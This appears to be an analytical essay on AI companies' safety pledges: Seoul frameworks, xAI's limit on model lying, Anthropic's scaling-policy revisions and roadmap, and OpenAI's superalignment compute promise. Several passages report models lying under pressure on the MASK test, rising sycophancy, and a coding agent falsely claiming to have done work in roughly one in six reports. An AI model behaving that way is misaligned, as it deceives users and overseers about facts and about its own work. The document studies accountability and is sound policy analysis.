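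Better data can help governments act, but it is an output, and some outcomes have been disappointing. Malaria cases fell from 79 per 1,000 people at risk in 2000 to 59 in 2015, then rose to 64 by 2024. DTP3 vaccination coverage was 85 percent in both 2015 and 2024. The pandemic explains part of this, since it disrupted vaccination everywhere. New HIV infections did fall by 30 percent between 2015 and 2024, but neither malaria nor vaccination shows an acceleration comparable to the one in child survival that followed the Millennium Goals.

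## The Seoul pledge to publish AI safety frameworks by February 2025

The sixteen AI companies that made the Seoul pledge in May 2024 gave themselves less than nine months to publish a frontier safety framework. Anyone can check whether the document is on a company's website, but it is harder to judge whether the document contains what the company promised and whether the company follows it.

### What the companies promised

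According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, each company would explain in its framework how it measures the risks of its most capable models. It would also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds were due before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

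The deadline and the responsible parties were clear, but each company chose its own thresholds, and no government promised to judge the results. The UK government updated its web page for *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the deadline. The update added the companies that had joined since Seoul, bringing the total to 20, but it didn't show which companies had published a framework, so outside groups had to work that out.

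### Who published

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the summit, so they had met the main part of the pledge before they made it. Naver published its framework later in 2024, as did Magic, which joined the pledge after Seoul. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, around the deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI posted a draft that month. Nvidia, which also joined late, has a framework, but its publication date is harder to establish.

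That makes twelve, the number listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR does not count IBM, which summarised its existing practices, or Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on devices. The other six companies had published nothing.

By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks lack the promised thresholds: Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's. METR did find thresholds in xAI's, but it was looking at a later version, and the February draft had only placeholders. This is roughly how the 20 companies stood at the deadline:

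| What the company had published | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with thresholds | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Magic |
| Framework without finished thresholds | Cohere, Naver, xAI (possibly slightly late) | Nvidia (possibly after the deadline) |
| Some other document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

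The Midas Project (2025), a technology company watchdog, graded the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. It judged that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. Six original signatories also have no framework, and these may well be the same companies.

The number of companies that kept the promise therefore depends on the criterion. Of the sixteen, ten published something, seven published thresholds, and six satisfied The Midas Project. The first figure is the easiest to verify and the least informative. It includes Cohere, whose framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, which are real harms but mostly not the catastrophic risks the pledge was about.

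Even the second figure is generous, because many of the thresholds are vague. Microsoft, for example, rates a model's weapons risk as medium if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat, and as high if it gives a "meaningful uplift" with a novel one. Microsoft reasonably argues that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while the science is young, but someone there has to decide when assistance becomes meaningful, and an outsider would struggle to show that the decision was wrong. The Midas Project made the same complaint about the thresholds at every company it graded.

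### Whether the deadline made a difference

The pledge can't have caused the three frameworks that came before it. The best evidence that it caused the others is their timing. Of the ten original signatories that published, six did so in the month of the deadline, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It is very unlikely that all six finished at the same time for unrelated reasons.

Companies that did not sign the pledge provide a rough comparison group, which the Millennium Development Goals never had. As of December 2025, none of them had published a framework that METR counted, and every company on METR's list was a signatory. The pledge may not explain all of this difference, because companies that were willing to write a framework were probably also more willing to sign.

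The deadline seems to have stopped influencing companies as soon as it passed. Ten months later, METR counted only twelve frameworks, so at most two companies, Nvidia and xAI, published their first one late. The others that missed the deadline still had not published and faced few consequences.

Some of the February frameworks would probably have appeared eventually, since California began to require them from large developers in January 2026. However, lawmakers might not have written that requirement without the voluntary frameworks to build on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation uses these frameworks as a source and point of reference. Gallagher likewise argues, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that passing any law meant working with what the industry already did. The deadline therefore probably brought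 forward about half a dozen frameworks by up to a year and may have helped make the later laws possible.

### What xAI published

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* shows how little a company could publish and still have something to point to. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development", which excluded everything xAI had released or was building. It had eleven thresholds, all of them placeholders with an example attached. On a test of practical virology, for instance, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI admitted that its plans for evaluating loss of control were not fully developed, and said it planned to release an updated version "within three months".

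The draft's text is undated, but its file name includes the date 20 February 2025, so xAI may have posted it slightly late. Either way, the update was due in May. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is dated 20 August, about three months later.

The new version improved on the draft in some respects. xAI had worked with outside specialists to identify five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, and it described filters to stop its models from helping with them. But only two numerical limits replaced the eleven placeholders. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on the MASK test. xAI kept using several of the draft's virology, weapons and hacking tests but set no limits on the scores. It planned to add more limits later.

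Both limits concern how a model behaves rather than what it can do. They therefore don't fit the label "capability thresholds" very well, although METR counts xAI among the companies with such thresholds.

### The limit on lying

MASK measures whether a model says what it believes when pressured to lie. Testers first give the model a reason to lie. For example, they might ask it to write a press statement for a company with something to hide. They then ask about the same fact neutrally to find out what the model believes. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, they count that as a lie. All 1,000 questions are designed to pressure the model to lie, so a lying rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that it lies in half of its ordinary conversations.

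The limit was still lenient. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls it "comically bad". xAI's main model at the time, Grok 4, lied on 43 percent of the questions, so the company could meet the limit without improving anything. There is no sign that xAI chose the number to suit Grok 4, though, because 50 percent was already the example in the February draft.

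xAI's own documents give these results:

| Date | Model | Rate of lying | Against the 50 percent limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | 43% | Inside |
| August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | Over |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Inside |
| September 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | Over |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | Inside |
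| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | Inside |
| April 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified test |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | New grading, no pass or fail |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | 1.90% | New grading |

The first model over the limit was a coding model, described in xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which was last updated six days after the framework. xAI did not mention the limit there. It said the model's safety training, which taught it to answer any request that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited, may have made it more willing to lie when told to. xAI thought the result did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect many people to use the model as a general assistant.

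That reason is weak. In the same document, xAI says it ran the test because people *can* use the model for general chat. It also made no exception for coding models when it set the limit. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with a model that takes actions by itself, and it does seem odd to care less about honesty in a system that edits files and runs commands. xAI has since begun to measure this kind of honesty directly. Its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports a test of whether a coding agent claims to have done work that it never did. Grok 4.5's reports were fully true 84 percent of the time, well ahead of the two rival models tested, but roughly one in six still contained something false.

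xAI does have a better defence, which it did not use. Its framework allows for the possibility that, for a particular type of release, the benefits outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. A coding model might qualify. But if xAI can set the limit aside whenever it judges the benefits to be greater, the limit can't stop a release that xAI wants to make.

The second case, which has attracted less attention, is Grok 4 Fast. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), users could switch off the model's reasoning to get faster answers, and it then lied on 63 percent of the questions. Adding an instruction to be truthful cut that rate to 54 percent, which was still over the limit. With reasoning on, the instruction cut the rate from 47 to 21 percent. xAI wrote in one paragraph that it had included such an instruction in Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed model had none.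 It judged the overall risk to be low and advised developers who needed truthful answers to add the instruction themselves.

### What a score of 49 percent can show

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, reports a lying rate of 49 percent when the model reasons before answering. (Gallagher mistakenly calls this an honesty rate.) The score shows little more than that the model met the limit as xAI had written it.

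It doesn't show that the model would lie less than half the time in other situations of the same kind. If we treat the 1,000 questions as a random sample of such situations, a score of 49 percent has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true rate could easily be 51 percent.

The score doesn't show progress either. Grok 4.1 lied more often than Grok 4, and its rate of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) rose from 7 percent to 19 percent with reasoning and 23 percent without. xAI had named sycophancy as a risk in its framework but set no limit on it. A limit on one measure will not catch a model that gets worse on that measure but stays under the limit, or one that gets worse on a different measure.

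Grok 4.1's score was one point inside the limit, which looks suspicious. xAI may have aimed for the limit and no better, as English ambulance services did with their target. But a company has reason to do this only if crossing the limit has consequences, and xAI had already released two models that crossed it, so the limit may not have mattered enough to game. Finding out would require knowing whether xAI tested earlier versions of Grok 4.1, what they scored, and whether it stopped training for honesty once the score fell below 50.

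### How the limit disappeared

In December 2025 xAI issued a new document, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), to comply with California's law. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), does not include the limit on lying or any other numerical threshold for risk, and does not mention that there used to be one. In it, xAI promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable.

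xAI also changed the test. In April, its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported 27 percent on "a modified version" of MASK. It compared this with the 43 percent xAI had published for Grok 4 on the original test, and left out the more recent 49 percent. By July, xAI had switched to "MASK-Rectified", which does not count a false statement as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67 percent on this version, which xAI described as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

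There is a good case for the new grading, because a model that writes a dishonest character's lines on request isn't necessarily lying, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't. But xAI did not publish scores for the same model under both the old and new grading, so readers can't tell how much of the drop from 49 percent to below 1 percent came from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading. FAO caused the same problem when it changed how it counted hungry people in 2012, although it at least recalculated its earlier figures.

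Under the new grading, the rate nearly tripled with the next model, to 1.90 percent in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). This is still low, and because no limit was in force, it didn't affect whether xAI had kept a promise. xAI also reports there that Grok 4.6 is below its framework's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge. The public framework gives no figures for these thresholds, so readers can't check this.

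In the terms used for development targets, xAI missed its limit, then changed the indicator, and then retired the limit without declaring whether it had met it, all in less than a year.

### Disputes at OpenAI and Google

Few of the other companies set numerical limits, so it is harder to tell whether they have broken a promise. Gallagher describes two disputes from February 2026 that depended on the wording of a framework.

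OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Critics thought this rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own, and that OpenAI's safeguards fell short. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods. It conceded that it had no robust way to measure that ability. A requirement that depends on an ability nobody can reliably measure may never take effect, however capable the model becomes.

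In Google's case, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the earlier evaluations still applied because the underlying model was the same, and later said that Google had run additional ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document, which led Gallagher to suspect that the update had already been running on the new model. This is only an inference, and Google may have run the tests it said it did, but nobody outside the company could check before the release.

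Gallagher's organisation campaigns for stricter rules, so it has reason to look for failures. But neither dispute would have arisen in the same way if someone other than the company had decided what the framework required.

### The White House commitments

Before the Seoul pledge, starting in 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. These commitments offer a comparison because they had no common deadline. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the commitments. The average score was 53 percent, but it was only 17 percent for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy.

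The study gives credit only for what companies disclose, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would score zero. The 17 percent therefore probably underestimates how well companies guard their models. Companies have some good reasons not to publish the details, but they could describe their general standards or let an outside auditor confirm them without helping a thief.

These scores don't show whether a deadline would have helped, because the companies and tasks differ from those in the Seoul pledge. The security results do show that companies can publish a framework and still provide little public evidence of acting on it. METR found provisions for protecting model weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, yet this is where Wang and colleagues found the least public evidence of action.

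## Anthropic's scaling policy and OpenAI's four-year alignment goal

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is older than the Seoul pledge and has a longer record of changes than most such frameworks. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) made several promises about timing, one tied to the calendar and the others to capability triggers.

The policy relied on AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Anthropic placed its models of 2023 at Level 2. Level 3 was for models that could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and Level 4 was left for later. By February 2026 the company had loosened or dropped four of its promises:

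| Promise | Change | Timing | Where Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities every three months | Lengthened to six months in October 2024 | After one round of tests finished three days late | The policy's changelog, and a web page that also admits the delay |
| Define Level 4 before training a Level 3 model | Dropped on 31 March 2025 | Less than eight weeks before the first Level 3 release | The changelog; the web page mentions only the replacement |
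| Protect Level 3 models from theft by most insiders | More insiders exempted on 14 May 2025 | Eight days before Level 3 took effect | The changelog and the web page |
| Pause if safeguards are not ready | Replaced by narrower conditions on 24 February 2026 | Before it fell due | The new policy; the announcement avoids the word "pause" |

### The three-month tests

Anthropic had promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late.

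Being three days late on a three-month deadline is trivial, and outsiders would probably never have known if the company hadn't told them. But Anthropic responded by doubling the interval, explaining that the shorter one had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. This explanation is plausible, and the problem resembles what happened at the English eye hospital that met its target for new patients by neglecting existing ones.

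Under the new rule, Anthropic should "ideally" finish the tests and the decision based on them within about a month of the six-month mark. It could therefore finish a round about seven months after the last one without breaking any promise.

The same notice contains the more worrying admission that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Testing without these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

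Anthropic had also promised a safety margin. Its tests were supposed to give warning while effective compute could still rise sixfold before a model became dangerous. Since the company tested after every fourfold rise, no model should have become dangerous between tests. In one area, however, the tests weren't explicitly designed to establish that margin, and Anthropic said it had no way to predict one confidently. It dropped the sixfold figure from the new version of the policy but kept the fourfold interval, which no longer had the same justification.

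Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than minimal risk. It had very nearly kept its promise on timing, which is easy to check, but had more trouble achieving the purpose of the tests.

### Defining the next level

In 2023 nobody knew what a Level 4 model would look like, so Anthropic promised that before training a Level 3 model, it would describe the abilities that would place a model at Level 4 and design tests for early signs of them. This was a sensible way to set a deadline for work that could not yet be done.

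Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1. It argued that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels, and that it was more practical to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Fifty-two days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under Level 3.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* came out the same day. A company spokesperson told the newsletter that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog dates the removal to March 2025. Obsolete later clarified that Anthropic had disclosed the change in a document linked from its web page.

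"Quietly" is therefore only partly accurate. Anthropic said in the changelog that it had decided not to keep the promise, and explained why. On the web page, which more people would read, it announced the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but didn't mention the promise this replaced.

Anthropic also replied that it had defined thresholds for Level 4. The same revision did describe two abilities as thresholds, one of them giving substantial help to a state's weapons programme. But the original promise also included the warning tests, and Obsolete found no detailed ones in the policy. Anthropic had done perhaps half of what it promised, and it removed the promise shortly before it could be held to the rest.

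The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that Anthropic could change its policy at any time, because the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable. This process may prevent careless changes, but it doesn't stop a company from dropping a promise just before it falls due. According to Obsolete, the Trust itself was supposed to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors in total.

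### Which thieves the security had to stop

Level 3 security is meant to keep criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and others from stealing a model's weights. Until May 2025, Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from this standard. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, which left out the people best placed to steal a model. The company defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

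Anthropic argued that the relevant harm was unlikely to come from theft by an employee. The Level 3 danger was that large numbers of people with little training would get help with weapons, and they would more probably get around the public model's safeguards than obtain a stolen one. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For the danger of AI automating AI research, the company was more worried about sabotage by the model itself.

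These are decent arguments, but they were just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic rewrote the security standard. Because Anthropic made the change eight days before the standard took effect, readers may suspect that the company had found it could not meet the old wording. Anthropic doesn't say in the changelog whether it could have. It disclosed the change in both places and called it "a minor revision, amending a footnote", but the change is not so minor if the footnote determines which thieves the standard covers.

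### The promise to pause

Anthropic's commitment to pause was explicit in 2023, though people now often describe it as implied. The company wrote in bold type that it would pause scaling, or delay releasing new models, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

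From the start, the policy included a narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards a global catastrophe, but not because of ordinary competition. It wrote that it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

The second version, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. If another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. This exception nearly reversed the 2023 principle, but Anthropic put it in a footnote and left it out of the changelog's "most notable changes". Of all the revisions, this one best fits the definition of a quiet redefinition.

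As late as 2025, Anthropic still promised in the main text that, until Level 3 security was in place, it would pause training of any model at least as capable as one that needed that security.

Version 3.0 replaced all this. Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that could dramatically speed up research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has good safeguards, in which case it will match those safeguards. The company makes no promise for the situation it seems to expect, in which careless rivals are close behind. That is hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, which made no such exception.

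Anthropic also replaced its most demanding plans, such as security against the best-resourced states, with recommendations for the whole industry. It introduced a roadmap of dated goals and kept the Level 3 safeguards already in place.

After readers asked about the new wording, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. In the July version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" doing so. Any company can consider a pause, so this differs very little from having no policy on pausing.

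### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason given in the new policy is that it doesn't bind rivals. If one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. A unilateral pause could then leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

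Anthropic (2026) also says in the announcement that the thresholds turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, its models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can't make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more capable models exist by the time they finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but they aren't persuaded when a company can say only that it can't rule out the risk.

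Anthropic had expected governments to help with the higher levels, but governments have moved slowly. Some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined Level 4 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

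Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. The old policy therefore pressured Anthropic to understate what its models could do.

The timing makes this pressure plausible. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Version 3.0 then dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the lower threshold, however, would have required Level 3 security, which Anthropic had, and a written case that the model wasn't pursuing dangerous aims of its own, rather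 than a pause. The company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

I find the argument about incentives the most persuasive of these, but it supports more than one remedy. If a company can't be trusted to judge its own threshold when the penalty is large, one option is to remove the penalty, as Anthropic did, and another is to let somebody else judge.

The argument about rivals explains the change less well. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, when it promised to pause anyway and refused to use their models as an excuse. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead. This may be true, but any leading company would have reason to believe the same of itself.

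### The mixed verdict from GovAI

Williams and Freund wrote their analysis for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. An actual pause would have been a costly, believable signal that the danger was real. Acknowledging unacceptable risk in a report and then justifying going ahead would have much less effect.

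Williams and Freund came to a more favourable view, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. In their view, the company had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

Their approval is conditional. They say Anthropic let people believe that its promise was more binding than it was. They think it could have made easy commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval for releasing very capable models, and that it should lobby harder for regulation if only regulation can solve the problem. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic has since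 partly addressed this last objection by giving the Trust the power, in April, to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

The preference for honesty seems right if the only alternatives are the three on their list. But even if Anthropic would never have paused, the promise may have done some good by changing what the company's staff worked on. Anthropic says the threat of being unable to launch a model made it develop better filters for dangerous biology questions before May 2025. It hopes the roadmap will create the same pressure without the threat.

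Nine months after dropping the commitment, Anthropic held back a model anyway. On 30 November 2026, it delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. In the essay announcing the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

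The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down even when its policy allows it to continue. Anthropic did so unilaterally, which it had warned in June could backfire, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). The company's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026), though six weeks is short compared with the pause of years that a missing safeguard might require. The delay applies to general release, whereas the 2023 promise also covered training, and Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends.

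### OpenAI's promise to solve alignment by 2027

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI set the much more ambitious target of solving superintelligence alignment within four years. Superintelligence alignment means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike would head a new "Superalignment" team to lead the work. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort.

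OpenAI's four-year goal was unusual among AI pledges because it promised an outcome. OpenAI wrote that solving the alignment problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it was solved, but didn't say who would speak for that community.

The amount of computing power pledged depends on which total the 20 percent refers to, so the figure is less precise than it looks. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips in the first year and its supply then tripled every year.

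| Reading of the promise | Chips for alignment in the fourth year |
|---|---|
| A fifth of one year's computing, spread evenly over four years | 5,000 |
| A fifth of the original chips, reserved for all four years | 20,000 |
| A fifth of whatever the company has at the time | 540,000 |

The words "to date" rule out the last reading, which is probably the one most people remember. Under the middle reading, the team would have less than 1 percent of the company's 2.7 million chips by the end. "Secured" is also unclear, because it could include chips the company had ordered but not received.

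OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after ten months, when Sutskever and Leike resigned. The team had published some research, including experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that products had taken priority over safety. Fortune then reported, citing anonymous sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

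Leike's public complaint makes the report more credible, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the promise. The company had four years to supply the computing power and could have left most of it until the end. Only OpenAI has the figures that would show whether it kept the promise.

OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. In August 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the July 2023 promise as a commitment to give at least 20 percent of computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This version is more generous in one way, since it drops the words "to date", but it is much easier to meet, because "safety efforts" could include testing and filtering today's products. Sharing the computing power among teams was not new, since OpenAI had said in 2023 that it expected other teams to contribute to alignment. But Altman broadened its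 purpose from alignment to safety efforts in general, and presented the new version as what the company had said all along.

The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't missed its target yet. But it broke up the team responsible for the goal without declaring the goal met, missed or withdrawn, and researchers are far from agreeing that the problem is solved.

### Pause commitments at other developers

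The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In 2026 it found that four of them had weakened or removed commitments to pause. Anthropic's documents fit that description, since the company removed a general promise to pause and kept a conditional one.

Other companies have made milder changes of the same kind. In its first framework, in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not continue developing a model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. In April 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It promised to check first that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to publicly acknowledge any such change. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework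 might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Counting developers hides these differences, since adding a conditional exception is much less drastic than deleting a promise. The order of events is more informative. Anthropic put an exception in a footnote in October 2024 for cases where rivals are careless, Google DeepMind and OpenAI added theirs within the next six months, and Anthropic then based its whole policy on the same reasoning. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They may be right, although companies facing the same competitors could have arrived at the same exception independently.

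## Anthropic's roadmap of dated safety goals in 2026

When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026, it moved its specific plans for safety work to a separate web page, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists goals in security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, each with a target date, and logs changes to them. A second page, *Previous goals*, has the old wording of goals that Anthropic has finished or altered. Outsiders can therefore check these goals more closely than most AI safety pledges.

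### Twelve goals and what became of them

Anthropic has published twelve dated goals, counting its two security prototypes separately. It set eight on 19 February, two on 2 April and two on 19 October. The table shows their status on 24 November 2026.

| Goal as first worded | First date | Logged changes | Latest status | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security "moonshots": have "selected and begun 1-3 project(s)" | 1 April 2026 | 2 April: completed, with two projects chosen | Completed | Met on time |
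| Data retention: write "a comprehensive internal report", then set a new goal or announce that there won't be one | 1 April 2026 | 2 April: report finished on 29 March; 5 May: no new goal | Completed | Met on time |
| Policy roadmap: "develop and share a set of ambitious policy proposals" | 1 July 2026 | 8 July: completed | Completed | Met on time |
| Claude's Constitution: keep it up to date, check training data against it, assess models | 1 October 2026 | 10 July: updating rule reworded; 19 October: retired | Retired | Retired |
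| Red-teaming: a method that "matches or exceeds" the collective ability of bug bounty participants | 1 January 2027 | 19 October: completed | Completed | Met on time |
| Attack investigations "with minimal or no human involvement" | 1 January 2027 | None | Listed | Pending |
| "Moving toward an 'eyes on everything' state" in AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Listed | Pending |
| Security: achieve "a strong majority" of a list of improvements | 1 July 2027 | 19 October: two areas added | Listed | Pending |
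| Secure research prototype, Phase 1: an inventory and "preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | 15 May 2026 | 5 May: moved to 30 September; 29 July: typing error in the date corrected; 19 October: "broadly achieved" | Completed | Re-dated |
| A prototype of "provable inference" | 30 September 2026 | 19 October: achieved and renamed | Completed | Redefined |
| Proposal on embedded third-party evaluators | 15 December 2026 | None | Listed | Pending |
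| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | None | Listed | Pending |

"Met on time" means Anthropic did the work by the original date, even if it logged the result later. "Re-dated", "redefined" and "retired" mean the same as they do for development targets. A goal whose date moved counts as re-dated even if Anthropic met the new date. If two marks apply to a goal, the table gives the more important one.

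By this marking, Anthropic met four goals on time and none late. It re-dated one, redefined one and retired one, and five are pending. Anthropic counts more generously, listing six of the seven closed goals as completed and one as retired.

Two of the marks are debatable. The deadline for choosing moonshot projects was 1 April, and Anthropic says it had chosen them "by April 2nd", so it may have been a day late. The inference prototype may have met its goal as first worded.

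Three of the four goals met on time required only a document or a decision, and Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" about two of those. Except for red-teaming, the goals that required more than that were the ones that changed.

### The two security prototypes

The moonshots are research projects on defending Anthropic's models against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic chose two, one of which was a small mock-up of an extremely secure research environment, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. The first phase of the mock-up project, an inventory of the necessary parts and a rough analysis of costs and timelines, was due on 15 May.

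Ten days before that date, Anthropic postponed the deadline to 30 September. It had decided to put the resources into its longer list of security improvements because it expected greater safety benefits there. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within the next year or two. The change extended the task from six weeks to six months, but the new date was still within the six months that Anthropic had originally allowed for each project to answer its main questions.

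In October Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, listed the controls it needed, and begun implementing them. But it had not focused on physical security, "in favor of other work".

Read strictly, the dated promise covered only the inventory and the analysis, so the physical part may not have been due yet. But the analysis was due, and Anthropic reports no estimate of costs or timelines beyond the productivity tests. The status line in its archive lists the project as completed on 30 September.

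In May Anthropic was sceptical about isolated networks, but by October it planned to run some of its systems in isolated environments "in the near future". The project may have changed the company's mind. If it did, Anthropic was right to postpone the project rather than drop it. Some of the physical work may also return with a later deadline, since Anthropic added the physical security of datacentres to its July 2027 goal on the same day.

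The second project was meant to protect against attackers who secretly modify a model after Anthropic has trained it. The company promised a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs so that Anthropic can trace them to a particular set of weights. The project looks like a success. Anthropic now has a prototype that works on its live systems. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which has already exposed one harmless glitch.

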